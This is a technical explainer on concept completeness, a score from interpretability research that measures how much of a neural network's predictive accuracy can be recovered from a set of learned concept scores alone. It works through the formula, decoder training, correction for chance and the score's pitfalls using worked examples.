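# Concept Completeness: Measuring How Much Task-Relevant Information a Network's Learned Concepts Capture

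## Concepts inside a network, and the question of whether they are enough

Concept completeness is a measure used in interpretability, the study of how trained machine learning models arrive at their outputs. A neural network turns an input such as a photograph into a prediction such as "zebra" through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the numbers before it. Nobody assigns meanings to these intermediate numbers, but concept-based explanations describe them through properties a person could name, such as stripes in a picture or rude service in a restaurant review. The word "concept" also covers candidates for such properties that an algorithm finds by itself. Completeness measures how much of what the network predicts someone can recover from a whole set of concepts alone. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues,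 2019) introduced the standard score for it.

### From a photograph to concept scores

A network that sorts animal photographs into classes such as zebra, horse and tiger can be split in two at one of its layers. The part before the split, Φ, turns a photograph x, for example of a zebra, into a long list of numbers called activations. The part after the split, the head h, turns the activations into a probability for each class. The whole prediction is therefore f(x) = h(Φ(x)).

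In VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, cutting the network at the fifth convolution layer gives a list of 25,088 numbers for one photograph, with 512 at each position in a 7 × 7 grid. The positions correspond to overlapping square patches of the picture. To choose where to cut, Yeh and colleagues start at the layer closest to the prediction and move backwards until the user is happy with the result, since late layers encode more abstract concepts and early layers more specific ones.

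A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations that represents a concept. The concept score is how far an input's activations extend in that direction, usually calculated as the inner product of the activations and the concept vector. If each patch had only two activations and the vector for "striped" were (0.6, 0.8), a patch of the zebra's flank with activations (3, 4) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and a patch of grass with activations (4, −3) would score 0. With ten concept vectors and 49 positions, the photograph has 490 concept scores in place of 25,088 activations. Completeness concerns whether the information lost in this reduction mattered to the prediction.

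There is no agreed definition of a concept. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) don't define the term precisely, but they require that examples of a concept be meaningful on their own, resemble one another and matter to the prediction. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition, in which a concept is any function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1. Treating concepts as straight-line directions is a common additional assumption.

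### Where the concepts come from

The direct way to get a concept vector is to collect examples of the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gather photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and run both through Φ. They fit a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped side, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. A few dozen images can be enough, and they need not come from the network's training data.

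Kim and colleagues use TCAV, short for "testing with CAVs", to test whether the concept matters. For each zebra photograph, they take the directional derivative ∇h_k(Φ(x)) · c, where h_k is the head's output for the class zebra and c is the concept vector. A positive value means that a tiny step towards "striped" raises the zebra output. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs with a positive value. Because random photographs also yield a vector, they repeat the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. On two widely used image networks, they found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. A vector can also capture more than its label suggests. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector learned from photographs of CEOs, pinstripes ranked highest.

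TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought to propose. Ghorbani and colleagues removed that limit with ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation). ACE cuts about 50 images of a class into segments at three levels of detail, passes each segment through the network, and clusters segments with similar activations. It then discards outliers, treats each cluster as a candidate concept, and ranks the clusters by TCAV score. The tyre and the police logo ranked high for police vans. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, which makes sense given that 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

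Clustering is one of several ways to discover concepts. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats them all as matrix factorisation. Each method stacks the activations of many inputs into a matrix A and approximates A with the product of two smaller matrices, one holding concept scores and the other concept vectors. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) describes how the methods differ in their constraints. K-means clustering assigns each input to exactly one concept. Principal component analysis keeps the concept vectors at right angles. Non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers, which tends to make the concepts easier for people to interpret but the reconstruction less accurate. A sparse autoencoder uses a small trained network to compute the scores and allows only a few to be nonzero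 for any input. With every method, a person still has to examine the concepts and name them.

### Concept bottleneck models

TCAV and ACE leave the network as it is. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) instead builds concepts into the network from the start. A concept bottleneck model's prediction depends on the input only through concept scores. Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have one neuron per concept, and train on examples labelled with both their class and their concepts. One of their models grades knee arthritis from x-rays through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. Another identifies 200 bird species through 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The x-ray model did slightly better than an ordinary network, while the best bird model made errors on 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for the ordinary one. The advantage is that a radiologist who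 sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that score, and the prediction changes accordingly.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) avoids the need to label the training data with concepts by converting a network after it has been trained. The researchers freeze the first part of the network, project its activations onto a bank of concept vectors, and fit a new, sparse linear predictor on the resulting scores. The concept examples can come from another dataset. With eight concepts, a skin-lesion classifier kept nearly all its performance, scoring 0.947 against the original 0.963 on a measure where 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% even with 170 concepts. The researchers suspect that their bank lacked the concepts needed for such fine distinctions,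 though the restriction to a sparse linear predictor may account for some of the loss. When they added a second predictor that used the raw activations, accuracy rose to 68.0%.

Conversion can fail if the network never learned a concept, because there may be no good direction for it. Training from the start avoids this problem. Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to read the bird attributes off an ordinary network and got 9.3% of them wrong, compared with about 3% in their bottleneck models. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes how even a bottleneck model trained with concept labels can end up more accurate than its concepts can explain.

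The completeness score uses the bottleneck but keeps the network's own head instead of a new predictor. A decoder, g, maps the concept scores back to activations, which the head takes as input.

### Important concepts and sufficient ones

In the zebra example, TCAV might give high scores to ten concepts, including striped, black-and-white and high-contrast. But the ten largely repeat one another, and none describes the animal's shape. A white tiger would also score high on most of them. Someone who had only these ten scores could rule out horses but would have to guess between zebra and tiger, and adding a single concept for body shape might settle the matter.

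Completeness measures whether a set of concepts is sufficient to explain a network's predictions, which TCAV scores do not. Yeh and colleagues point out that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still be very insufficient for understanding the predictions. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) adds that several mildly related concepts may be found while the critical one is missed. The TCAV score counts the sign of each derivative and ignores its size, so a concept that only slightly raises the zebra prediction for every zebra photograph gets a perfect score of 1.

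Ghorbani and colleagues tested something close to sufficiency. They added segments back to images in order of importance, and the top five concepts were enough to reach roughly 80% of the original accuracy. This is encouraging for ACE, but the test used image segments, which can contain more than the concept itself. A segment showing a jersey also contains colour, outline and perhaps an arm, and the network's head can use all of these.

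A set of concepts is sufficient when its scores contain all the information needed to recover the network's prediction. If v(x) is the vector of concept scores for input x, the set is sufficient when some decoder g exists such that h(g(v(x))) ≈ f(x), where h is the network's head and f(x) is its prediction. Exact sufficiency is rare, so the completeness score, η, measures how close a set comes. It is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that remains when the head receives only what g can rebuild from the scores. Sufficiency is a property of the whole set, not of individual concepts, and it does not require the concepts to be understandable. For example, treating each of the 512 neurons at each position of VGG-16 as a concept would give a sufficient set that explains nothing.

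### Two senses of faithfulness

Sufficiency is a claim about information, not about how the network works. People can confuse the two, mostly because of the word "faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, so, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions.

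One proxy for faithfulness is output agreement. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, pair an explanation with a surrogate, a function that computes an output from the explanation alone. They count the explanation as completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the network's output on every input. They include the completeness score among measures of this kind, though it fits a little loosely because it compares the recovered predictions with the correct labels, not with the network's own predictions. If the network mistakes a zebra for a horse, a concept set that recovers "horse" matches the network's prediction, but the score treats this as an error. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using human-provided labels in faithfulness tests because an explanation should account for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

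Inferring a model's reasoning from agreement between predictions requires a strong assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg spell it out as the claim that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The head might, for example, respond to the zebra's stiff, upright mane and hardly at all to its stripes. If every striped, horse-shaped animal in the photographs also has such a mane, scores for "striped" and "horse-shaped" will still recover "zebra" perfectly, but the explanation will name the wrong property.

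The other sense is causal use, meaning that the network's output depends on what the explanation names. Testing this requires intervening in the computation. Researchers routinely do so when they study circuits, which are small subnetworks that carry out one task inside a larger model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes the procedure for a language model that reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The experimenter replaces the activations outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted sentence, and the circuit is faithful if the model still predicts "Mary". In the zebra example, one would remove the stripe direction from the activations and check whether the head's output changes. Kumar and Ahuja object that it is unclear how to delete one concept without disturbing others, and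 that the altered activations may be unlike any that real inputs produce, which would make the head's response to them uninformative.

Some papers use "faithful" for a further property. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) calls concept scores faithful when they match the concepts they are supposed to measure, so that the "striped" score is high when there are stripes. Koh and colleagues call a very similar property "concept accuracy", which avoids giving "faithful" two meanings.

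### Other properties called completeness

"Completeness" has several unrelated meanings in neighboring research. In feature attribution, which divides a prediction among input features such as pixels, it means that the shares add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for a baseline such as a black image. This axiom comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Kůr and colleagues call this property "attribution completeness" and use "model completeness" for recovering the network's outputs from concepts.

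Research on disentanglement looks for representations that separate the known factors behind a dataset. In this field, completeness measures how few learned variables are needed to predict each factor. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) gives a factor such as object colour the top score of 1 when a single learned variable is enough to predict it, and 0 when all variables contribute equally. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that the overall score can approach 1 even when the representation omits some factors entirely. A concept set that omitted the same factors would be less complete in Yeh and colleagues' sense if the prediction depended on them.

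The criterion for circuits is the most demanding of these. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a hypothetical model with two identical circuits in parallel, where either one alone matches the model's output but is only half the mechanism. A complete circuit must therefore still behave like the full model when researchers disable the same subset of the circuit's parts in both, whichever subset they choose. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) still applies this criterion. The 2022 paper's own circuit, which handles sentences like the one about John and Mary in the language model GPT-2 small, reached 87% of the full model's performance and passed when researchers disabled parts at random. But a search for the worst subsets found gaps between the circuit and the model as large as 87% of the model's original performance.

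## How the completeness score is computed

To compute the completeness score, Yeh and colleagues measure accuracy with the original activations and with the concept scores alone, subtract the accuracy of random guessing, a_r, from both, and take the ratio:

η = (A_concepts − a_r) / (A_network − a_r)

A_network is the share of examples on which the class with the highest output matches the correct label, y. A_concepts is the same share when the output comes from the concept scores, v(x), by way of the decoder g and the head h:

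A_concepts = sup_g P[y = argmax_k h_k(g(v(x)))]

Here argmax_k picks the class k with the highest output, and sup_g means the highest accuracy that any choice of g can reach.

### Preparing the concept scores

Yeh and colleagues first scale the activations of each part of the input to length 1. A part might be one of the 49 patches of a photograph, or ten consecutive words of a film review. Concept vectors also have length 1, so the inner product of a part's activations and a concept vector is the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between −1 and 1. The patch of zebra flank that scored 5 in the earlier example would now score 1, because its activations (3, 4) point in the same direction as the concept vector (0.6, 0.8).

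They then set every inner product below a threshold, β, to zero. A high value means that a patch is close to the concept, but a low one means only that it isn't, and they treat differences between low values as meaningless. In a preprint version of the paper, Yeh and colleagues report using thresholds of 0.2 for a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, 0.3 for film reviews and 0 for animal photographs, where they removed only negative values. The exact choice mattered little on the synthetic data, where the completeness of the concepts they found stayed above 0.93 for thresholds from 0 to 0.3.

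Finally, they scale the remaining scores of each patch to length 1, for numerical stability. Suppose a patch scores 0.60 for "striped", 0.10 for "grassy" and 0.25 for "horse-shaped". With β = 0.2 the middle score becomes 0, and scaling turns the rest into 0.92 and 0.38. A fainter patch with scores of 0.48, 0.10 and 0.20 ends up with the same numbers. The scaling keeps the mix of concepts in a patch and discards their overall strength. With a single concept, every score that survives the threshold becomes 1, which leaves a plain yes or no for each patch. (If no score in a patch survives, the formula would divide by zero, so an implementation has to leave those scores at zero.)

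Some studies vary this procedure. A 2022 book chapter by Yeh and colleagues uses the plain inner products, without a threshold or scaling. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) scales the scores but applies no threshold. These choices affect how much information reaches the decoder, so two studies could report different completeness scores for identical concept vectors.

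### Training the decoder

For VGG-16 with ten concepts, the decoder g has to reconstruct 25,088 activations from 490 concept scores. The definition allows g to be any function, but in their experiments Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer perceptron with 500 hidden units. This small network combines its inputs into 500 intermediate numbers, then combines those into the output.

Training passes labelled examples through the whole chain and adjusts the weights of g in many small steps, while the weights of Φ and h stay fixed. Accuracy is a poor guide for these steps because a small change to g usually doesn't change any predictions. The usual substitute is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the correct label. If the head gives a zebra photograph a probability of 0.40 for "zebra" and 0.50 for "tiger", the loss is 0.92. A step that raises "zebra"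 to 0.45 lowers the loss to 0.80, even though the photograph is still misclassified. The same procedure can adjust the concept vectors along with g, which turns the score into a method for finding concepts.

This training rewards correct labels and not accurate reconstruction. A decoder can do well with activations that no photograph would ever produce. The two aims coincide only in special cases, one of which Yeh and colleagues describe in the preprint. Principal component analysis finds the directions that allow the closest linear reconstruction of the activations. They prove that these directions are also the most complete concepts if the following conditions hold:

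- the head preserves all distances between activations;
- the network's outputs match the labels perfectly;
- the input has a single part, and the concept scores are plain inner products;
- the decoder is linear, and squared error replaces accuracy.

The proof relies on the fact that principal component analysis minimises the distance between the original and the rebuilt activations. A distance-preserving head keeps that distance the same in the outputs. Since the original outputs equal the labels, the rebuilt outputs are as close to the labels as they can be. Yeh and colleagues call the assumptions extremely stringent. A real head can turn a small difference in activations into a large difference in output, so a close reconstruction may still lead to the wrong class.

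### Why the head stays fixed

Yeh and colleagues keep h rather than train an entirely new network on the concept scores, as post-hoc concept bottleneck models do with their new linear predictor. They keep it so that the score takes account of the architecture and weights of the network they want to explain, and because fitting only g takes much less computation.

Keeping the head h fixed saves computation, but it restricts the score less than one might expect. Suppose g stores one typical set of activations for each class, such as one that h classifies as zebra, one as horse and one as tiger. It can then map the concept scores to a class and output the stored activations for that class, so that h predicts it. g can therefore turn any rule for guessing labels from concept scores into a prediction by h, provided that each class has some activations for which h predicts it.

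The 2022 chapter by Yeh and colleagues describes A_concepts as the accuracy of the best possible classifier that has only the concept scores. Under this definition, the head has no influence on the numerator. The network still matters because the concept scores come from its activations and its accuracy is in the denominator. But the head affects the measured value of A_concepts only when the decoder is too simple or too poorly trained to do the classification alone.

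The decoder's capacity is therefore an important choice. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026), in its version for the computer vision conference CVPR, replaces earlier complex surrogates with a linear one, partly because the complex ones fail a simple check that random concepts should score as less faithful.

### Correcting for chance

Subtracting a_r gives concepts a score of 0 if they allow no better accuracy than random guessing. The correction can change the score a good deal. Suppose a network's accuracy is 0.90 and falls to 0.74 when the head must rely on concept scores. With ten equally common classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time, so η = (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80. With two, it is right 50% of the time, so η = (0.74 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60.

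| Equally common classes | Chance accuracy | Network's accuracy above chance | Accuracy above chance from concepts | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The network loses 16 percentage points of accuracy in every row. With two classes, its accuracy started only 40 points above chance, so the same drop is a larger share of that margin.

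The accuracy from the concepts alone can also be calculated from the score. Yeh and colleagues report a completeness of 0.97 for four concepts in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. If chance is 0.5, the accuracy from the four concepts alone must have been about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or 0.89. A score of 0 is less informative about what the concepts contain. In one of the paper's examples, which uses the exclusive-or function, a set with all but one of the relevant features still gets 0.

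Yeh and colleagues define a_r as the accuracy of random prediction, which is ambiguous when some classes are more common than others. For example, suppose a skin-lesion classifier has an accuracy of 0.95 on data in which 90% of lesions are benign. A decoder can ignore the concept scores and always output activations that the head classifies as benign, which is right 90% of the time. If a_r is the accuracy of a coin toss, 0.50, even useless concepts get η = 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89. If a_r is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, they correctly get 0.

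The problem also affects the synthetic dataset. Each image has 15 yes-or-no labels that depend on which of five shapes it contains, and Yeh and colleagues average the accuracy over the labels. Many of these labels are unbalanced. For example, one is "yes" if any of three shapes is present, which is true of seven images in eight. Always choosing the most common answer for each label gives an accuracy of about 64%. The network's accuracy is 0.999, so with a_r = 0.50 a concept set that contains no information could score 0.28.

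One remedy is to replace accuracy with a measure that class balance doesn't affect. For a skin-lesion dataset, Ghosh and colleagues use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher output than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however rare malignant lesions are.

Even with the right value for chance, η is unstable when the network is barely better than guessing. If a two-class network has an accuracy of 0.60, the denominator of η is only 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, so a change of one percentage point in the concept-based accuracy shifts η by 0.10.

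### The best decoder and the trained one

Researchers can't search all possible functions for the best g, so they estimate completeness using the decoder they trained. This estimate can be higher or lower than the true value.

If the decoder is too simple or its training stops too early, the completeness estimate is too low. Suppose there are ten classes, the network's accuracy is again 0.90, and the best possible decoder would reach an accuracy of 0.82, but the trained one reaches only 0.74. The true completeness is 0.90, but the researchers would report 0.80. They could not tell from the score alone whether the concepts lack the missing information or the decoder failed to extract it. They could check by training larger decoders for longer and seeing whether the score on new data rises.

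Ghosh and colleagues used a two-layer decoder with 1,000 neurons rather than 500. They split a trained network into several small interpretable models, each of which handles some of the inputs. On the dataset of 200 bird species, they report a completeness of 0.9 for their method's ten most significant concepts and 0.75 for those of a version of the post-hoc concept bottleneck model. Their network had an accuracy of 0.92 and chance is about 0.005, so the scores correspond to accuracies of roughly 0.83 and 0.69. Because they used the same decoder design for both methods, the comparison is more trustworthy than either number alone. Comparing their 0.9 with a score from Yeh and colleagues would be much riskier, since the two groups used different decoders and prepared the scores differently.

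A reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' 2020 NeurIPS paper complained that it did not carefully discuss how the method depends on the architecture of the decoder g, the threshold β or the choice of layer. The reviewer found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's rating. The published paper still doesn't report completeness scores for the same concepts with different decoders, so it is hard to know how much a score like 0.97 depends on the decoder.

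An estimate can also be too high if researchers measure accuracy on the examples they used to train the decoder. A fully connected decoder that turns 490 scores into 25,088 activations through 500 hidden units has about 12.8 million adjustable weights, enough to fit accidental features of a training set. For their animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues trained on 26,905 images and kept 2,965 for evaluation. An accuracy of 0.74 on 2,965 images has a standard error of about 0.008, so small differences between concept sets may be due to chance.

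The definition of completeness breaks down unless the decoder g is tested on held-out data. Yeh and colleagues define A_concepts as the best accuracy any g achieves on V, "the set of validation data". If V is a fixed list of examples, the best g memorises their labels. As long as no two examples with different labels have identical concept scores, this g is right every time, even if the concept vectors are random. With ten classes and a network accuracy of 0.90, every concept set that meets this condition would get η = (1 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 1.125.

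The reviewer also noted that the submission did not define V and that its notation treated a set of examples as a probability distribution. The 2022 chapter by Yeh and colleagues has a better formulation, which defines the accuracies over the whole population of inputs and uses validation data only to estimate them. In practice, this means training g on one set of examples and measuring its accuracy on another. Researchers who also use the second set to choose the decoder's size need a third set for the final score, because choosing the best of several results favors lucky ones.

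### Scores above 1

The score can exceed 1 even when the procedure is followed correctly. Training fits g to the correct labels, so g may correct some of the network's errors, and each correction counts as a success in A_concepts.

The completeness score can exceed 1 if the decoder g corrects errors made by the original network. Suppose the original head misclassifies zebras photographed at dusk as horses, although their activations still give a high score for "striped". A decoder trained on the labels can map that score to the activations of a typical zebra, which the head classifies correctly. If such corrections raise accuracy from 0.90 to 0.92 on a task with ten classes, where chance accuracy is 0.10, the score is (0.92 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 1.025. In general, if g could restore the original activations exactly from a concept set, the set's true completeness is at least 1, and any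 error g can correct raises it further.

A score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the network and the concept-based route make the same predictions. On 1,000 photographs, the network might misclassify 100 and the concept-based route a different 100. Both have an accuracy of 0.90, so η = 1, yet their predictions differ on up to 200 photographs. Counting how often the two predictions agree would reveal the difference.

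### Scores for one class and for a dataset

A single number can hide large differences between classes. Yeh and colleagues also define a completeness score for each class j:

η_j = (A_concepts,j − a_r,j) / (A_network − a_r)

Here a_concepts,j is the concept-based accuracy on examples of class j alone, and a_r,j is the accuracy of random guessing on them. The class scores use the decoder from the overall calculation rather than a new one trained for each class. They also use the overall denominator, so their average, weighted by the number of examples in each class, is η.

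For example, a network might have an accuracy of 0.90 on a dataset with equal numbers of zebras and horses. If its concept-based accuracy is 0.84 on zebras and 0.64 on horses, the class scores are 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85 and 0.14 / 0.40 = 0.35. The concepts therefore appear to capture much less of the information needed to classify horses. The average of the two scores is 0.60, which matches the overall score for an accuracy of 0.74 in the earlier two-class example.

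The shared denominator makes class scores easy to misread. Suppose the original network is right about 98% of zebras and 82% of horses, and a concept set preserves all its predictions. The zebra score is then 0.48 / 0.40 = 1.2 and the horse score is 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.8. Nothing is missing for either class; the scores differ because the network is less accurate on horses. A decoder that makes the head predict "zebra" every time scores even higher on zebras, at 1.25, but gets −1.25 on horses. It therefore makes sense to look at class scores together, alongside the network's accuracy on each class.

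Yeh and colleagues also mention a version that needs no trained network and measures how well concepts explain a dataset. They replace Φ and h with functions that return their input unchanged, and replace the network's prediction with the label. A_network is then 1, because the labels always match themselves, and the formula becomes

η_data = (A_concepts − a_r) / (1 − a_r)

With no head to interpret activations, g has to predict the class itself. With ten classes, an accuracy of 0.74 now gives a score of 0.64 / 0.90 = 0.71, compared with 0.80 when the score was measured against a network with an accuracy of 0.90. This version of the score cannot exceed 1. It suits tables of data better than photographs, because a concept is now a direction in the raw input. A blood pressure column is meaningful by itself, but probably no direction in raw pixel values corresponds to "striped".

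### How the definition developed

Yeh and colleagues' first draft, *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2019), proposed two definitions of completeness, one motivated by prediction performance and the other by variability. The version published in 2020 kept only the performance-based approach, which uses the accuracy ratio.

A revised preprint by Yeh and colleagues already has this single definition but explains the concept scores differently. It treats whether a concept is present in each part of the input as a yes-or-no variable, and the thresholded inner product as proportional to the probability of "yes". β therefore cannot be negative there, because a negative threshold could produce a negative probability. In the published version, the inner products measure closeness and do not need a probabilistic interpretation, though Yeh and colleagues still use the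 comparison with probabilities to motivate their method for finding concepts.

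## What a high or low score says about a concept set

The completeness score is based on the concept of a sufficient statistic, which Ronald Fisher introduced around 1920. Suppose someone flips a bent coin ten times to estimate its chance of landing heads. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic for that chance because, once we know that seven flips came up heads, we learn nothing more about the coin from their order. In general, a summary T(X) of data X is sufficient for an unknown quantity θ if the distribution of X given T(X) does not depend on θ.

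In the case of concept completeness, the summary is the list of concept scores, v(x), and the network's prediction replaces θ. Yeh and colleagues assume that the scores of a complete concept set are a sufficient statistic for the prediction. Because a trained classifier always gives the same output for the same input, this means that inputs with identical concept scores must have identical outputs. The ten stripe-like concepts from the earlier example would violate this condition if a zebra and a white tiger had the same ten scores but different outputs. In their 2022 chapter, Yeh and colleagues explain that when the condition fails, the network is probably using information that the concepts don't capture.

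If the concept scores are sufficient, some decoder can reproduce every output of the network, so the true completeness score η is at least 1. A true score below 1 therefore proves that the concepts are insufficient, but a score of 1 doesn't establish sufficiency, partly because accuracy doesn't measure most of what the network outputs.

### Changes that accuracy misses

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. Suppose a network gives a mole a 98% probability of being benign, while the route through the concept scores gives it 55%. Both predict "benign", so η is the same as if the two probabilities had matched, even though a doctor might well order a biopsy at 55% and not at 98%.

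A common measure of such differences is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k), where p_k is the network's original probability for class k and q_k is the recovered one. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the mole example it is 0.50. If the recovered probability had been 90%, it would be 0.05.

In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) show that this happens in practice. They took images that ResNet-34, an image classifier, labelled correctly, rebuilt the activations from concepts, and passed them to the unchanged head. The concepts came from ICE and CRAFT, two established methods that use non-negative matrix factorisation. With CRAFT's concepts, the head recognised only 40% of the trains, a failure that shows up in accuracy. For English springers, a breed of dog, both methods preserved the correct class every time, but the KL divergence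 was still high.

Because the decoder learns from the correct labels, it may also be more confident than the network. For example, it may give a blurry zebra a probability of 0.9 where the network gave 0.5. Anyone who needs to explain a network's confidence should also compare the full outputs.

### Relevant concepts that score zero

A low score is also easy to misread. Yeh and colleagues imagine a network that computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of several independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. XOR returns 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Each bit is treated as a concept.

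Suppose a decoder knows two of three bits, A = 1 and B = 0. The output is 1 if C is 0 and 0 if C is 1. Both cases are equally likely, so the decoder can only guess. The same is true for any other values of A and B, and for any other pair of bits. The accuracy from two bits is therefore 0.50, the same as chance, and η = (0.50 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0. With all three bits, the decoder is always right and η = 1.

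Yet A and B matter to every prediction, since flipping either one always changes the output. Two bits unrelated to the output would also get η = 0. The score shows that a set is not enough by itself, but it doesn't show whether its members are relevant.

TCAV can miss these concepts too. In the simplest smooth version of the function, raising A increases the output when B and C are equal and decreases it when they differ. Of the four inputs whose output is 1, two have equal B and C and two don't, so A's TCAV score is 0.5, which means no effect under this method.

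Something similar can happen in language. Suppose each film review in a set contains "good", "not good", "bad" or "not bad", and all four are equally common. A network that classifies the reviews correctly uses two concepts, whether there is a negation and whether the adjective is positive. Neither concept alone predicts the verdict better than chance. Real reviews are less balanced, so each concept would probably receive some credit, but too little to reflect its role in the network.

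### Computing the score for one yes-or-no concept

For a single concept that is either present or absent, and a network that answers yes or no, the best accuracy can come from counting instead of training. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, prove a formula for this case. They write yes and no as +1 and −1, for the network's answer f(x) and for the concept c(x):

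A_concepts = ½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ)

The sum has one term for inputs with the concept (ℓ = 1) and one for inputs without it (ℓ = −1). E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ] is the network's average output in each group, which is 1 if the output is always yes, −1 if it is always no, and 0 if it is yes and no equally often.

The decoder's only information is whether the concept is present, so it has to give one answer for all inputs with the concept and one for all inputs without it. The best choice is the more common answer in each group. If the network outputs yes for a share p of a group, that choice is right for a share equal to the larger of p and 1 − p, which is ½ + ½|2p − 1|. Counting yes as +1 and no as −1, the network's average output in the group is 2p − 1, so averaging the decoder's accuracy over the two groups gives the formula.

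Feng and colleagues also replace the correct labels with the network's own predictions. They argue that someone studying how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decisions doesn't need to know whether the applicant later repaid the loan. With this change, the network's accuracy is always 1.

Suppose the network says yes to 90% of inputs with the concept and 60% of those without it, and the two groups are equally large. The average answers are 0.8 and 0.2, so the best accuracy is

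½ + ½ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

The network outputs "yes" more often than "no" in both groups, so the best decoder always predicts "yes", with or without the concept. Because the network outputs "yes" for 75% of all inputs, this decoder is right 75% of the time. If the researchers set chance at 0.50, they get η = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50 even without a concept, as with the unbalanced skin-lesion data. With chance at 0.75, the score is 0.

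The following table varies how often the network outputs "yes" when the concept is absent. When the concept is present, that rate is fixed at 90%.

| Yes without the concept | Best accuracy with the concept | Accuracy of the most common answer | η, chance = 0.50 | η, chance = most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

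Correcting for the most common answer fixes the inflated score in the top row, but a score of 0 is a little too low. The concept raises the chance of a yes from 60% to 90%, but it scores 0 because it never changes the best guess. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, would give the concept some credit, because knowing it removes about 0.09 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the network's answer, or 11%.

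The word "sufficient" is ambiguous here, because a concept can be sufficient for an answer and still get a low completeness score. Feng and colleagues associate completeness with sufficiency and TCAV with necessity. In one of their examples, a photograph showing a Persian cat is sufficient but not necessary for the answer "cat". Suppose half of all photographs show cats, a tenth show Persian cats, and the network recognises all of them. The presence of the concept "Persian cat" then guarantees the answer "cat", but the decoder still has to guess about the other 90% of photographs. Its best accuracy is 0.60, so η is only 0.20. To score 1, a single concept must determine the answer both when it is present and when it is absent.

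Counting also works for several yes-or-no concepts. Researchers can group inputs by their combination of concepts and take the most common answer in each group. Ten concepts give at most 1,024 groups, which is manageable with a large dataset. But with 490 graded scores per photograph, nearly every photograph would be alone in its group, and the most common answer would just be that photograph's own. The general score therefore needs a trained decoder.

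### Too many concepts

A perfectly sufficient set can still contain unnecessary concepts. Adding a concept never lowers the ideal score, because the decoder can ignore it. This holds even when each patch's concept scores are scaled to length 1, since the decoder can drop the new concept's score and rescale the rest. The measured score may dip slightly because training is imperfect. A score of 0.95 from four concepts is therefore much more informative than the same score from 400.

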